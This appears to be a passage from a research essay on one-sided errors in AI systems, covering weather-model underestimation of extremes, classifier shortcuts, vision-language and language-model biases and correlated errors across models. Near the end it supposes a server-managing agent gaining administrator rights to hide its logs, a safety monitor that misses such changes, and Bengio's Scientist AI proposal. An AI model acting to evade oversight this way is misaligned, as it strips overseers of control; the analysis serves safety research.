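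*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains why this loss favours blurred forecasts. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once for the missing storm and once for the false one. Suppose a storm will add 20 metres per second to the wind in one of two neighbouring grid cells, and each cell is equally likely. A forecast that picks one cell has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, which averages 400. A forecast that leaves the storm out also has an error of 400. Adding 10 metres per second to both cells reduces the error to 200, but this forecast always underestimates the strongest wind.

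The same trade-off applies to whole weather patterns. If the true pattern has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the two have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, a full-strength forecast costs 0.8 and one at 60% strength costs 0.64. The calculation holds separately at each spatial scale. Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, so the loss weakens them most.

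This blurring comes from the averaging over unseen details described earlier. A blurred map can be the best available estimate of the mean, so it may contain no approximation error. Reading it as a forecast of the storm's strength produces a one-sided error.

### How far the forecasts fall short

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, tested ten AI models on two heatwaves and two cold outbreaks. Where the temperature was more than two standard deviations from the local norm, the forecast error grew roughly linearly with the size of the departure. For forecasts made five days ahead, the slope was between about 0.34 and 0.56 for cold and at most about 0.28 for heat. A slope of 0.5 means that for each further standard deviation of cold, the forecast underestimates the cold by another half a standard deviation.

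Garg and colleagues also argue mathematically that every data-driven model must understate unprecedented extremes. But their own measurements include an exception in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, where AIFS, a network from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), had a slope of about 0.001. Its slope was about 0.44 in both cold outbreaks.

Even ideal forecasts would show part of each slope, because the places were selected for their observed temperatures. The slope would be 0.5 in the earlier example, where the signal and noise are equally large. More generally, the slope for an ideal forecast of this kind equals the unpredictable share of the variance. Ideal forecasts could produce the slopes measured for cold if between a third and just over half of the variance in temperature were unpredictable five days ahead.

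Comparing how often a model forecasts records with how often records occur avoids this selection. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) for three AI models and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. They used forecasts for 2022 over land, one to ten days ahead, and defined a record as a value beyond any ERA5 value for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The table gives the number of records forecast for each record that occurred.

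| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

All three AI models forecast too few records of every kind, while HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred. HRES missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora missed 73% of heat records, but only 29% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms.

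Rain shows a similar pattern. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (Luitel, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast's forecasts with satellite estimates for the monsoons of 2021 to 2024. The forecasts of average rainfall over the whole monsoon region were only 0.15 to 0.36 millimetres a day too low, but the 95th percentile of daily rainfall was about 20 millimetres in the forecasts and 29.4 in the observations. Over the Western Ghats, a mountain range near India's west coast, forecasts of peak rainfall were 15–20% too low one day ahead and 25–30% three days ahead.

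An earlier version of that analysis found a large wet bias, about 5 millimetres a day over the core of the monsoon region, because a processing mistake had cut the observed rainfall roughly in half. The mistake made the network's dry bias look like a wet one.

The training data can also be wrong. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared GraphCast and two other AI models with Indian rain gauges. The models predicted too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain, but their rainfall distribution closely matched that of ERA5, their training data. Some of the shortfall was already in the data, so a network that fitted the data perfectly would reproduce it. GraphCast still predicted noticeably too little of the heaviest rain in all four regions tested. For temperature and wind, the AI models' errors were 15–45% larger when measured against weather stations than against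 ERA5.

### How the method of evaluation changes the verdict

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues scored the same forecasts in several ways. HRES generally did best when the score covered only cases in which a record occurred, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. HRES did much worse than the AI models at longer lead times on a score that covers every case but counts only the part of the error beyond the record threshold. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it isn't neutral either.

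Which model has the smallest errors on extremes can also depend on the reference data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) re-examined forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, FuXi. For record heat and cold two days ahead, all three had smaller errors than HRES when compared with ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when compared with ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. For record winds, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

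The two reference datasets, ERA5 and the operational analysis, often disagree about whether a record occurred. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports about 623,000 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 796,000 in the operational analysis. Only 317,000 cases appeared in both. A network trained on one dataset can therefore appear to miss records that exist only in the other.

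### Changing only the loss

Subich and colleagues tested whether GraphCast's blur came from its loss. At one spatial scale, let $a$ be the amplitude of the forecast, $b$ the amplitude of the truth and $\rho$ their correlation. The squared error is then

$$(a-b)^2+2ab(1-\rho).$$

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude and the second penalises imperfect correlation. But the second term also contains $a$, so a network can reduce it by weakening the forecast. The modified loss removes this incentive:

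$$(a-b)^2+2\max(a^2,b^2)(1-\rho).$$

With $b=1$ and $\rho=0.6$, the ordinary loss is lowest at $a=0.6$ and the modified loss at $a=1$. So a network trained on the modified loss should keep features at full strength even when it can't predict their exact positions.

Subich and colleagues continued training an existing copy of GraphCast with the new loss, without changing its architecture. This took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They report that the effective resolution, the finest scale at which the forecasts behave realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

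These two figures are based on different criteria. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter wavelengths. The modified model had no comparable loss, so the researchers used the wavelength at which its longer forecasts began to contain too much energy, about 160 km. The change was clearly large, but the ratio of the two figures does not measure its size.

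The modified version also forecast stronger storms. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian of 2022 within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the storms in the original's forecasts became weaker as lead time increased. The modified version kept them about as strong as in the operational analysis, which somewhat underestimates their strength. Both versions predicted the storms' tracks equally well.

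The original network could therefore already forecast where storms would go, and briefly training it with a new loss made it forecast stronger ones. The new loss produces a realistic amount of fine detail, but some of that detail will be in the wrong place because it is still unpredictable.

### Recalibrating the forecasts

A forecast that is too low can still be informative. If a model's forecasts of 36°C are often followed by temperatures of 40°C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning when the model predicts 36°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure how much the forecasts for 2020 revealed about extremes. For each place and lead time, it converts every forecast into a distribution of outcomes, based on what had followed similar forecasts. The only constraint is that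 a higher forecast cannot lead to a lower distribution.

After this conversion, the AI models usually did better than HRES on extremes. GraphCast did better than HRES on monthly records for all the variables tested (temperature, wind, pressure and rain) at every lead time. Its forecasts therefore tended to rank extreme cases in the right order even when their values were too low. Consistent with this, the later study of records in 2022 found that the models differed little in how well they distinguished extreme cases from ordinary ones. Most of the differences in score came from miscalibration, much of which an engineer can correct without retraining the network.

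Biegert, Allen and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same year they tested on, so the scores show the best a recalibrated forecast could achieve. They also fitted distributions for Pangu-Weather and HRES on 2018 and 2019 and tested them on 2020. The ranking of the two models largely held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the scores generally fell further short of the ideal at more extreme thresholds. One likely reason is that the fitted distributions contain only values from the fitting data, so they assign no probability to a temperature above all of those. Recalibration therefore works better for ordinary extremes than for unprecedented ones.

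### Models that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer networks produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. Some are trained with a loss that scores the whole set as a probability distribution, and others learn to turn random noise into one plausible weather state at a time. Neither approach trains the network to predict a single average map, so training largely stops rewarding blurry forecasts.

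Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, ran three older single-forecast models 50 times each from slightly different starting conditions. This narrowed the gap to models designed to produce ensembles but did not close it.

Wessel and colleagues tested two of the newer models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on forecasts of record heat in 2022, made up to five days ahead. About 97 records occurred for every 100 that WeatherNext 2 predicted on average, and 94 to 96 occurred for every 100 that WeatherGen predicted, so both models predicted slightly too many. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted too few, with 148 records occurring for every 100 it predicted. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for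 WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The AI models' advantage was smaller when the forecasts were compared with weather station measurements. In that comparison, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records entirely and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%.

Further into the extremes, the remaining errors no longer go in the same direction across models and variables. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one on two-day forecasts of heat more than two local standard deviations above the old record. Two of the AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, predicted about two thirds as many such events as occurred, and the other two predicted more than twice as many. The physics-based ensemble predicted more than eight times as many. Only 28 cases occurred, so these ratios are uncertain. For comparably extreme winds ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 predicted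 about five times as many events as occurred.

The physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records in one study and too many in the other. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis as the truth and counted every record. For this comparison, Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, worked on a coarser grid and counted only the most extreme records. The sign of the same forecasting system's error can therefore depend on how researchers define the event and which data they treat as the truth.

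A better average score can also come mostly from cases without extremes. WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than the physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat records two days ahead. About 99% of this improvement came from cases in which no record occurred, because the model gave a record less probability in those cases. That is useful in a warning system, but it is not evidence that the model predicts records better when they do occur.

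Forecasts of tropical cyclones and extreme rain are harder to assess because there are fewer cases. Wessel and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI models can forecast cyclones and rain more extreme than any in the historical record. Almeida and colleagues found that the models they tested captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain.

### The loss, scarce data or spectral bias?

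The evidence is strongest for the loss function as a cause of these errors. Changing it in one network restored the strength of storms, and models trained to forecast a distribution no longer predict too few heat records overall. Differences in architecture seem to matter less. Garg and colleagues found that, on a standard measure of large-scale air pressure patterns, ten models with very different architectures shared about half of their error variance one day ahead and 60% five days ahead. We would expect shared errors if the models have the same loss, the same data and the same limit on what anyone can predict.

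But the loss does not explain everything. FourCastNet 3, one of the ten models, was trained on a loss for probability distributions and kept nearly all of its fine-scale energy, yet it had the steepest slope in the Texas freeze of 2021, above 0.55. Selection may account for part of this, because when cases are chosen for their extreme outcomes, even a forecast drawn at random from the correct distribution will on average be less extreme than what happened. But selection doesn't explain why the slope was steeper than in the other models.

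Scarce training data could explain why AIFS did well on heat but badly on cold, since the network and its loss were the same for both. Garg and colleagues suggest that ERA5 contains too few examples of the processes behind cold outbreaks, but they did not test this. Cold outbreaks may instead be harder to predict five days ahead, which would also steepen the slope. Researchers could test the effect of scarcity directly by removing some extremes from the training data, retraining the network and measuring how much worse it became. Records are also an imperfect measure of scarcity, because a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere on the globe that is in the training data, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out.

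The evidence on spectral bias comes from training. Subich and colleagues tracked temperature features with a wavelength of about 400 km while a coarser version of GraphCast was learning. The network first smoothed these features away, then gradually restored part of their strength as it learned to predict them. This resembles spectral bias because the fine detail arrived late. However, spectral bias concerns the frequencies of the function that the network computes, and the study measured frequencies within the weather map. For most of training, the features' strength also stayed close to their correlation with the truth, which is the strength that minimises squared error.

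So slow learning may determine when a network becomes able to predict fine detail, while the loss makes it blur whatever it cannot yet predict. A short period of training on a different loss removed much of the blur in the finished GraphCast, so unfinished learning was probably not the main cause.

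## Do classifiers and language models err one way on rare cases?

A forecast of temperature or wind can be too high or too low. Mistaking a duck for a sparrow is an error with no obvious direction, but most classifiers also give each label a probability, which can be too high or too low as well. For a rare case, they usually give too high a probability to the label of the common cases it resembles.

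### Photographs that break a shortcut

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided three datasets into groups by correct label and a shortcut feature. In Waterbirds, which they built by placing birds from photographs on new backgrounds, the shortcut is the background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 98.4% of the training birds on land are landbirds and 85.2% of those on water are waterbirds. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 98% of the men are not blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions.

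Sagawa and colleagues used standard models of the time and first trained them in the usual way, to minimise the average loss. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land (56 of 4,795) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men (1,387 of 162,770) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
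| MultiNLI | Sentences that follow despite a negation (1,521 of 206,175) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Waterbirds has only two labels, so a network that misclassifies a waterbird on land always labels it a landbird, and one that misclassifies a landbird on water always labels it a waterbird. The errors within each of these groups therefore all go in one direction, though they partly cancel over the whole dataset. Average accuracy hides them because complete failure on the smallest group would lower it by only 1.2 percentage points.

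The networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, so they had memorised the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy on Waterbirds was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The network was therefore nearly always following a misleading cue in that group, perhaps partly because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds.

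Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. This alone left accuracy on CelebA's worst group at 41.1%, because a network that has memorised every group has almost no loss left to reduce. Combined with early stopping, the method raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, but lowered average accuracy by one to three points. The ordinary networks could therefore have learned much better rules from the same examples, although the new method also required group labels for those examples.

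Such repairs may not extend beyond the groups that developers define. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the smallest group, for example by altering its mix of bird species. One existing method had scored slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 35% after the change.

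Accuracy gaps can also arise without a shortcut or a rare group. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, combined an easy task (flowers or aquatic mammals) with a hard one (medium-sized mammals or carnivores), using equal numbers of images. In the image classifier ResNet-18, joint training modestly widened the accuracy gap between the tasks, to 1.19 (± 0.12) times the gap after training on each task separately. The ratio was 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler network, but this may only mean that LeNet did badly on both tasks.

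Making ResNet-18 wider brought the ratio down almost to 1. In a test on photographs of faces, ResNet-18 estimated age least accurately for people whom annotators had labelled Black, and adding images of this group until it was about 1.6 times as large as the others narrowed the gap. But Bell and Sagun measured only accuracy, and a network can be wrong more often on a hard group while confusing its labels equally often in both directions. Their results therefore support a link between simplicity bias and larger errors, but don't show that those errors are one-sided.

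### Familiar answers from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, train on far more varied data but make similar mistakes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things so that the usual count was wrong. They gave birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and added or removed a star or stripe on national flags. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited pictures and some optical illusions and patterned grids, they were right 17% of the time and gave the expected wrong answer 76% of the time.

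A model that gives the familiar count will answer too low for a bird with an extra leg and too high for a flag with a missing star. The direction of the error is therefore predictable for each kind of edit, but the models have no general tendency to count too high or too low.

The models make these errors even though their vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers, capture the unusual feature. Vo and colleagues could recover the number of legs from the encoders' output with 95% accuracy, but the usual count outweighed this information in the models' final answers. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, presumably because the models then had fewer cues to the familiar object.

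An ideal predictor would strongly expect a dog in a blurred photograph to have four legs, but that expectation is much less reasonable when the photograph is clear. *CounterCount* (2026) found that people scored close to 100% on edited pictures of this kind, while the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on edited ones. When the models were wrong, they again mostly gave the usual count.

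Larger models do not always make fewer of these errors. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL correctly judged whether something was present in 31.9% of altered images, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so in 74.4%. But on counting, the smaller version scored 14.8% and the larger one 13.0%. GPT-5, a much stronger model overall, scored 15.1% on counting and gave the expected answer 84.5% of the time.

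Because edited pictures are unusual by design, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used questions from existing tests that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They kept 124 in which a misleading cue seemed to cause the mistake, such as ski poles in the hands of someone who was only walking. OpenAI's o3 model scored 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources but 29.0% on these, where guessing would give 40.7%. All 15 models tested scored below the guessing rate. GPT-4o's low score follows from how the researchers chose the questions, but they didn't use most of the other models to choose them, so the cues that misled GPT-4o evidently misled those models too.

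Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading cues raised its score from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning worked better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic images containing many different misleading cues, then tested it on cues not included in the training. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but fell by about 14% on ordinary questions, apparently because the model had been using shortcuts to get some of those right.

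### Probable text in place of correct text

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of existing text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this should make the models more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They gave GPT-4 the same instructions with different inputs, so that the correct output was either a probable sentence or an improbable string of words. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the correct output was probable and 53% when it was improbable. On a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% and 13%.

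The rarity of the task mattered too. GPT-4 correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

Many of the wrong answers were more common in text than the right ones. GPT-4 counted 30 letters in a string of 29, and 30 appears much more often in writing than 29. In an uncommon version of the cipher, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

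A bias toward probable text favours what people often write, whether or not anyone would like it to be true. If a model answers 30 for a string of 29 letters because 30 is common, it should also tend to answer 30 for a string of 31. A preference for large numbers would instead push both answers up. Frequency in text can differ from frequency in the world. Newspapers report plane crashes and ignore most safe landings, so a bias toward probable text could make a model overestimate the danger of flying. To predict the direction of such an error, we need to know what the training text contains, not which outcome would please the user.

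Training for reasoning reduced these errors but did not remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's gap.

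o1 sorted words into reverse alphabetical order, a rare version of a common task, about as well as into normal order. But it did worse on reverse order when all the words began with the letter *i*, which made sorting harder. Even where accuracy was almost equal, o1 sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version. Newer reasoning models may score close to 100% on all these tests, but the results for o1 show that a model can get a perfect score on an easy test and still have a weakness that appears on a harder one.

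### Forecasts of future events

Probability forecasts test the direction of error more directly because each one has a signed error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The events had already been decided, but the prompts omitted the results. On average, the models overestimated the probability of "Yes" by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points, respectively.

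Hedging toward the middle could cause this error. If 30% of the questions resolved "Yes", a forecaster who always answered 50% would be 20 points too high on average, whereas one who always answered 30% would have no average error. The result does not look like heavy reliance on the true base rate. Another possible explanation is that the models overestimate any event a question describes, because the description makes the event seem more likely. Asking the opposite question could distinguish these explanations. A model that hedges would give too low a probability to "Will this *not* happen?" when the event is unlikely, while a model that leans toward "Yes" would give too high a probability to both versions.

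Spiro also found that events the models gave about a 50% chance usually happened less often than that, which fits both explanations. The averages do not show how the models treated rare events, and all three models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

The forecasts were also much less accurate than those of Metaculus users. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability forecast, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, while the users scored 0.084. The models' scores rose to between 0.21 and 0.25 when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. But this filter removed questions on which all three models were confident and correct, so it would make their forecasts look worse even if they had seen none of the answers.

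How strongly a model that forecasts numerical series is pulled toward the average can depend on its design. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a forecasting model with similar size and training data. Chronos divides possible values into bins and predicts a probability for each, as a language model does for tokens. Chronos-Bolt predicts quantiles directly, and its forecasts return to the mean or median much more strongly. It also processes the series in blocks, and with blocks of 16 values it largely missed fast oscillations. Its developers chose these features because they improved results on standard tests, but the older Chronos gives better forecasts of chaotic systems, which change quickly and irregularly.

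### Different models often make the same mistake

Asking several models and combining their answers removes errors only if the models err differently. Spiro reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the signed errors of the three models and concludes that they work almost like a single forecaster. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half the questions resolve "Yes" and two forecasters each pick a probability between 0 and 1 at random. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

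$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+1/12}=0.75.$$

The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models share a bias. The overestimate of "Yes" in all three is better evidence.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because researchers can check whether two models choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. When wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even after the analysis accounted for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures.

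Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two models each independently picked the most tempting of three wrong options 75% of the time, and otherwise picked evenly between the other two, they would agree 59% of the time. So the agreement shows that errors concentrate on particular options, but not why.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of each model's confidence. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the chance that two models agree if each draws its answer from its own stated probabilities, and let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the chance for two unrelated models that are equally accurate. The similarity is

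$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

which is 0 for unrelated models and higher for models that make similar mistakes. For example, if two models each give the correct option 80% on average and there are four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or about 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Their measure treats all wrong options as equally tempting, so it cannot distinguish a flaw the models share from a misleading wrong option in the question.

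Errors in the answer key could also make good models appear to make the same mistake, because they would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. In a test of about 12,000 questions, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5% and a majority vote of 15 models on 84.3%.

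*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour when models estimate quantities. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme quantities and removed the tendency of errors to vary with the size of the answer. These adjustments make the result stronger evidence of shared errors than Spiro's. On one dataset, combining 15 models did not reduce the bias, which would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four if the errors had been independent. Removing questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

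Some shared errors may be unrelated to a question's subject. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Researchers can detect such a preference by reordering the options.

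### Shared learning biases or shared data?

The models may make similar mistakes because they learn in the same way or because they learn from much the same text. If the learning process is responsible, models trained on separate collections of text would still make similar mistakes, and a different architecture or loss might correct them. If the text is responsible, a model trained on different text should make different mistakes. In that case, a better network trained on the same text would reproduce the original mistakes more closely, so they would not be approximation errors.

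*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four language models from different companies deviated from the evidence about writing systems in similar ways. It attributes this to shared training text, reasoning that web text is essentially all the models have in common. But such models also have similar architectures and training methods, so the comparison cannot rule out a shared learning bias. Spiro reports that the models' biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. This fits the idea that models absorb human errors from text, but five data points are too few to establish it.

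Other results suggest that architecture is not the main cause. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company or a base architecture raised agreement by only 7 or 8 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, where average agreement was 42%. In preliminary tests by Goel and colleagues, using models based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, did not clearly reduce similarity. But all of these models were trained with gradient descent, so they could share biases that come from training.

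The patterned grids that Vo and colleagues used are the best evidence here for a learning bias. In each grid, the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and the models had to count the marks in that cell. The researchers invented the grids, so the models could not have learned the answers from a web page. Yet 56% of the models' wrong answers were the number that would have fit the surrounding pattern. The models could still have learned a general habit of continuing patterns from their training data, in which most patterns do continue.

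Models can also misunderstand a question in the same way. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini 3 models to estimate how strongly various factors affect an outcome. Across 34 such estimates, the errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. This is likely partly because the models confused a factor's overall association with the outcome with its effect when the other factors stay fixed. Removing this confusion from the errors lowered the correlation on real datasets, where the factors vary together, but not on a randomised test. The models therefore shared at least one other source of error, which a quirk of one company's training doesn't explain.

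## When could such errors be mistaken for a preference?

Errors can be mistaken for a preference when they seem useful to someone. Vision-language models consistently count two legs on birds in images edited to show a different number, but this error doesn't seem useful to anyone, so people don't suspect a preference. *Coordinated errors* are errors on many separate questions that together favour one outcome. A predictor that prefers that outcome could make them, but so could one that has failed to learn something.

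Errors caused by simplicity bias or spectral bias are hardest to distinguish from a preference when the affected cases share a consequence, some party gains from the errors, the errors persist across many different questions, and ordinary tests contain few of the affected cases. All four conditions can hold even if the network has no preference.

Errors often share a consequence because the input features they depend on also determine what happens next. A monitor trained without examples of unset variables will underestimate the harm of every command that depends on one, and many of those commands delete files. Investigators add to this pattern because, after an incident, they look for other allowed actions that led to the same kind of damage. They therefore find a group of errors with a common consequence even if the monitor made many errors with other consequences.

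Almost any error in estimating risk benefits someone, because low estimates help people who want to act and high estimates help those who want to stop them. For example, if an insurer's network predicts too few claims because training ended early, customers benefit by paying too little. The fact that someone benefits from an error is therefore weak evidence of a preference, unless that benefit could have influenced the network or its training.

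We should also expect errors caused by ignorance to persist. A network applies one learned function to every input, so a mistake in that function recurs wherever the relevant feature appears. Training a second network may not help, as Shah and colleagues showed with ensembles.

If tests contain few of the affected cases, both kinds of error go unnoticed until the network is in use. People then discover them through the damage they cause, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

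### A rare harm that is also complex

Suppose a software agent manages a company's servers, and a monitor estimates the chance that each change the agent proposes would let it hide its actions. A change does this only if it gives the agent administrator rights, the server stores the log of the agent's actions, and nobody else receives a copy of that log. Each condition is true of a tenth of the proposed changes, independently of the others, so one change in 1,000 is harmful.

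Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 when the corresponding condition holds and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is the product $x_1x_2x_3$. Writing each $x_i$ as $0.1+(x_i-0.1)$ and multiplying out splits this product into a constant, a part that depends on single conditions, a part that depends on pairs and a part that depends on all three. For a harmful change, the four parts are

$$0.001+0.027+0.243+0.729=1.$$

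A network that learns simple statistics before complicated ones would add these parts roughly in that order. The table gives the estimates that minimize squared error at each stage.

| What the network has learned | Estimate for a harmful change | Average squared error over all changes |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | 0.1% | 0.000999 |
| Single conditions as well | 2.8% | 0.000972 |
| Pairs as well | 27.1% | 0.000729 |
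| All three together | 100% | 0 |

If the monitor blocks only changes it scores above 5%, it will allow every harmful change until it has learned about pairs of conditions. Smoothing would cause errors in the same direction, because altering any one condition of a harmful change makes it harmless, so the correct answer for all of its nearest neighbours is zero.

A monitor that preferred the agent to escape oversight would also give these changes low estimates, since every missed change weakens oversight and benefits the agent. The errors recur on every server where the three conditions meet. More than a third of random tests of 1,000 changes would contain no harmful ones. Even a complete failure to learn about harmful changes adds only about 0.001 to the average squared error, so a developer would see an excellent score in either case.

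### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues propose recognising intention from behaviour by looking for an outcome that a system produces reliably but that "unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability". Their safety argument for Scientist AI relies on this idea. They argue that coordinated underestimates of harm would almost never arise by accident, so a training process that does not reward them should almost never produce them. Shared learning biases directly test this argument because they can produce coordinated errors without any aim.

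The proposal comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is developing it. The 2026 paper states requirements and proves results about them, but does not report a working system.

The training data consist of statements that are true or false. Most text is recorded as a claim by a particular source, so a thousand flat-Earth web pages mainly teach the network about the people who wrote them. A separate "factual" form covers direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. The network also uses this form for hypotheses, such as whether someone's claim is true, so users can ask about the world rather than about what people would say.

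The predictor $Q$ takes a question $y$ with context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y\mid x)$. Its training objective $J$ is zero only if every answer equals the posterior $P_n$. A component called the Explainer can generate intermediate statements. The predictor estimates the probabilities of these statements and combines them into an answer.

Training is *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the predictor is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. Developers may train it to forecast consequences, but they may not favour one version because its forecasts led to better results. If they later observe the effects of its answers, they can use those observations only as ordinary records in the data for a new training run.

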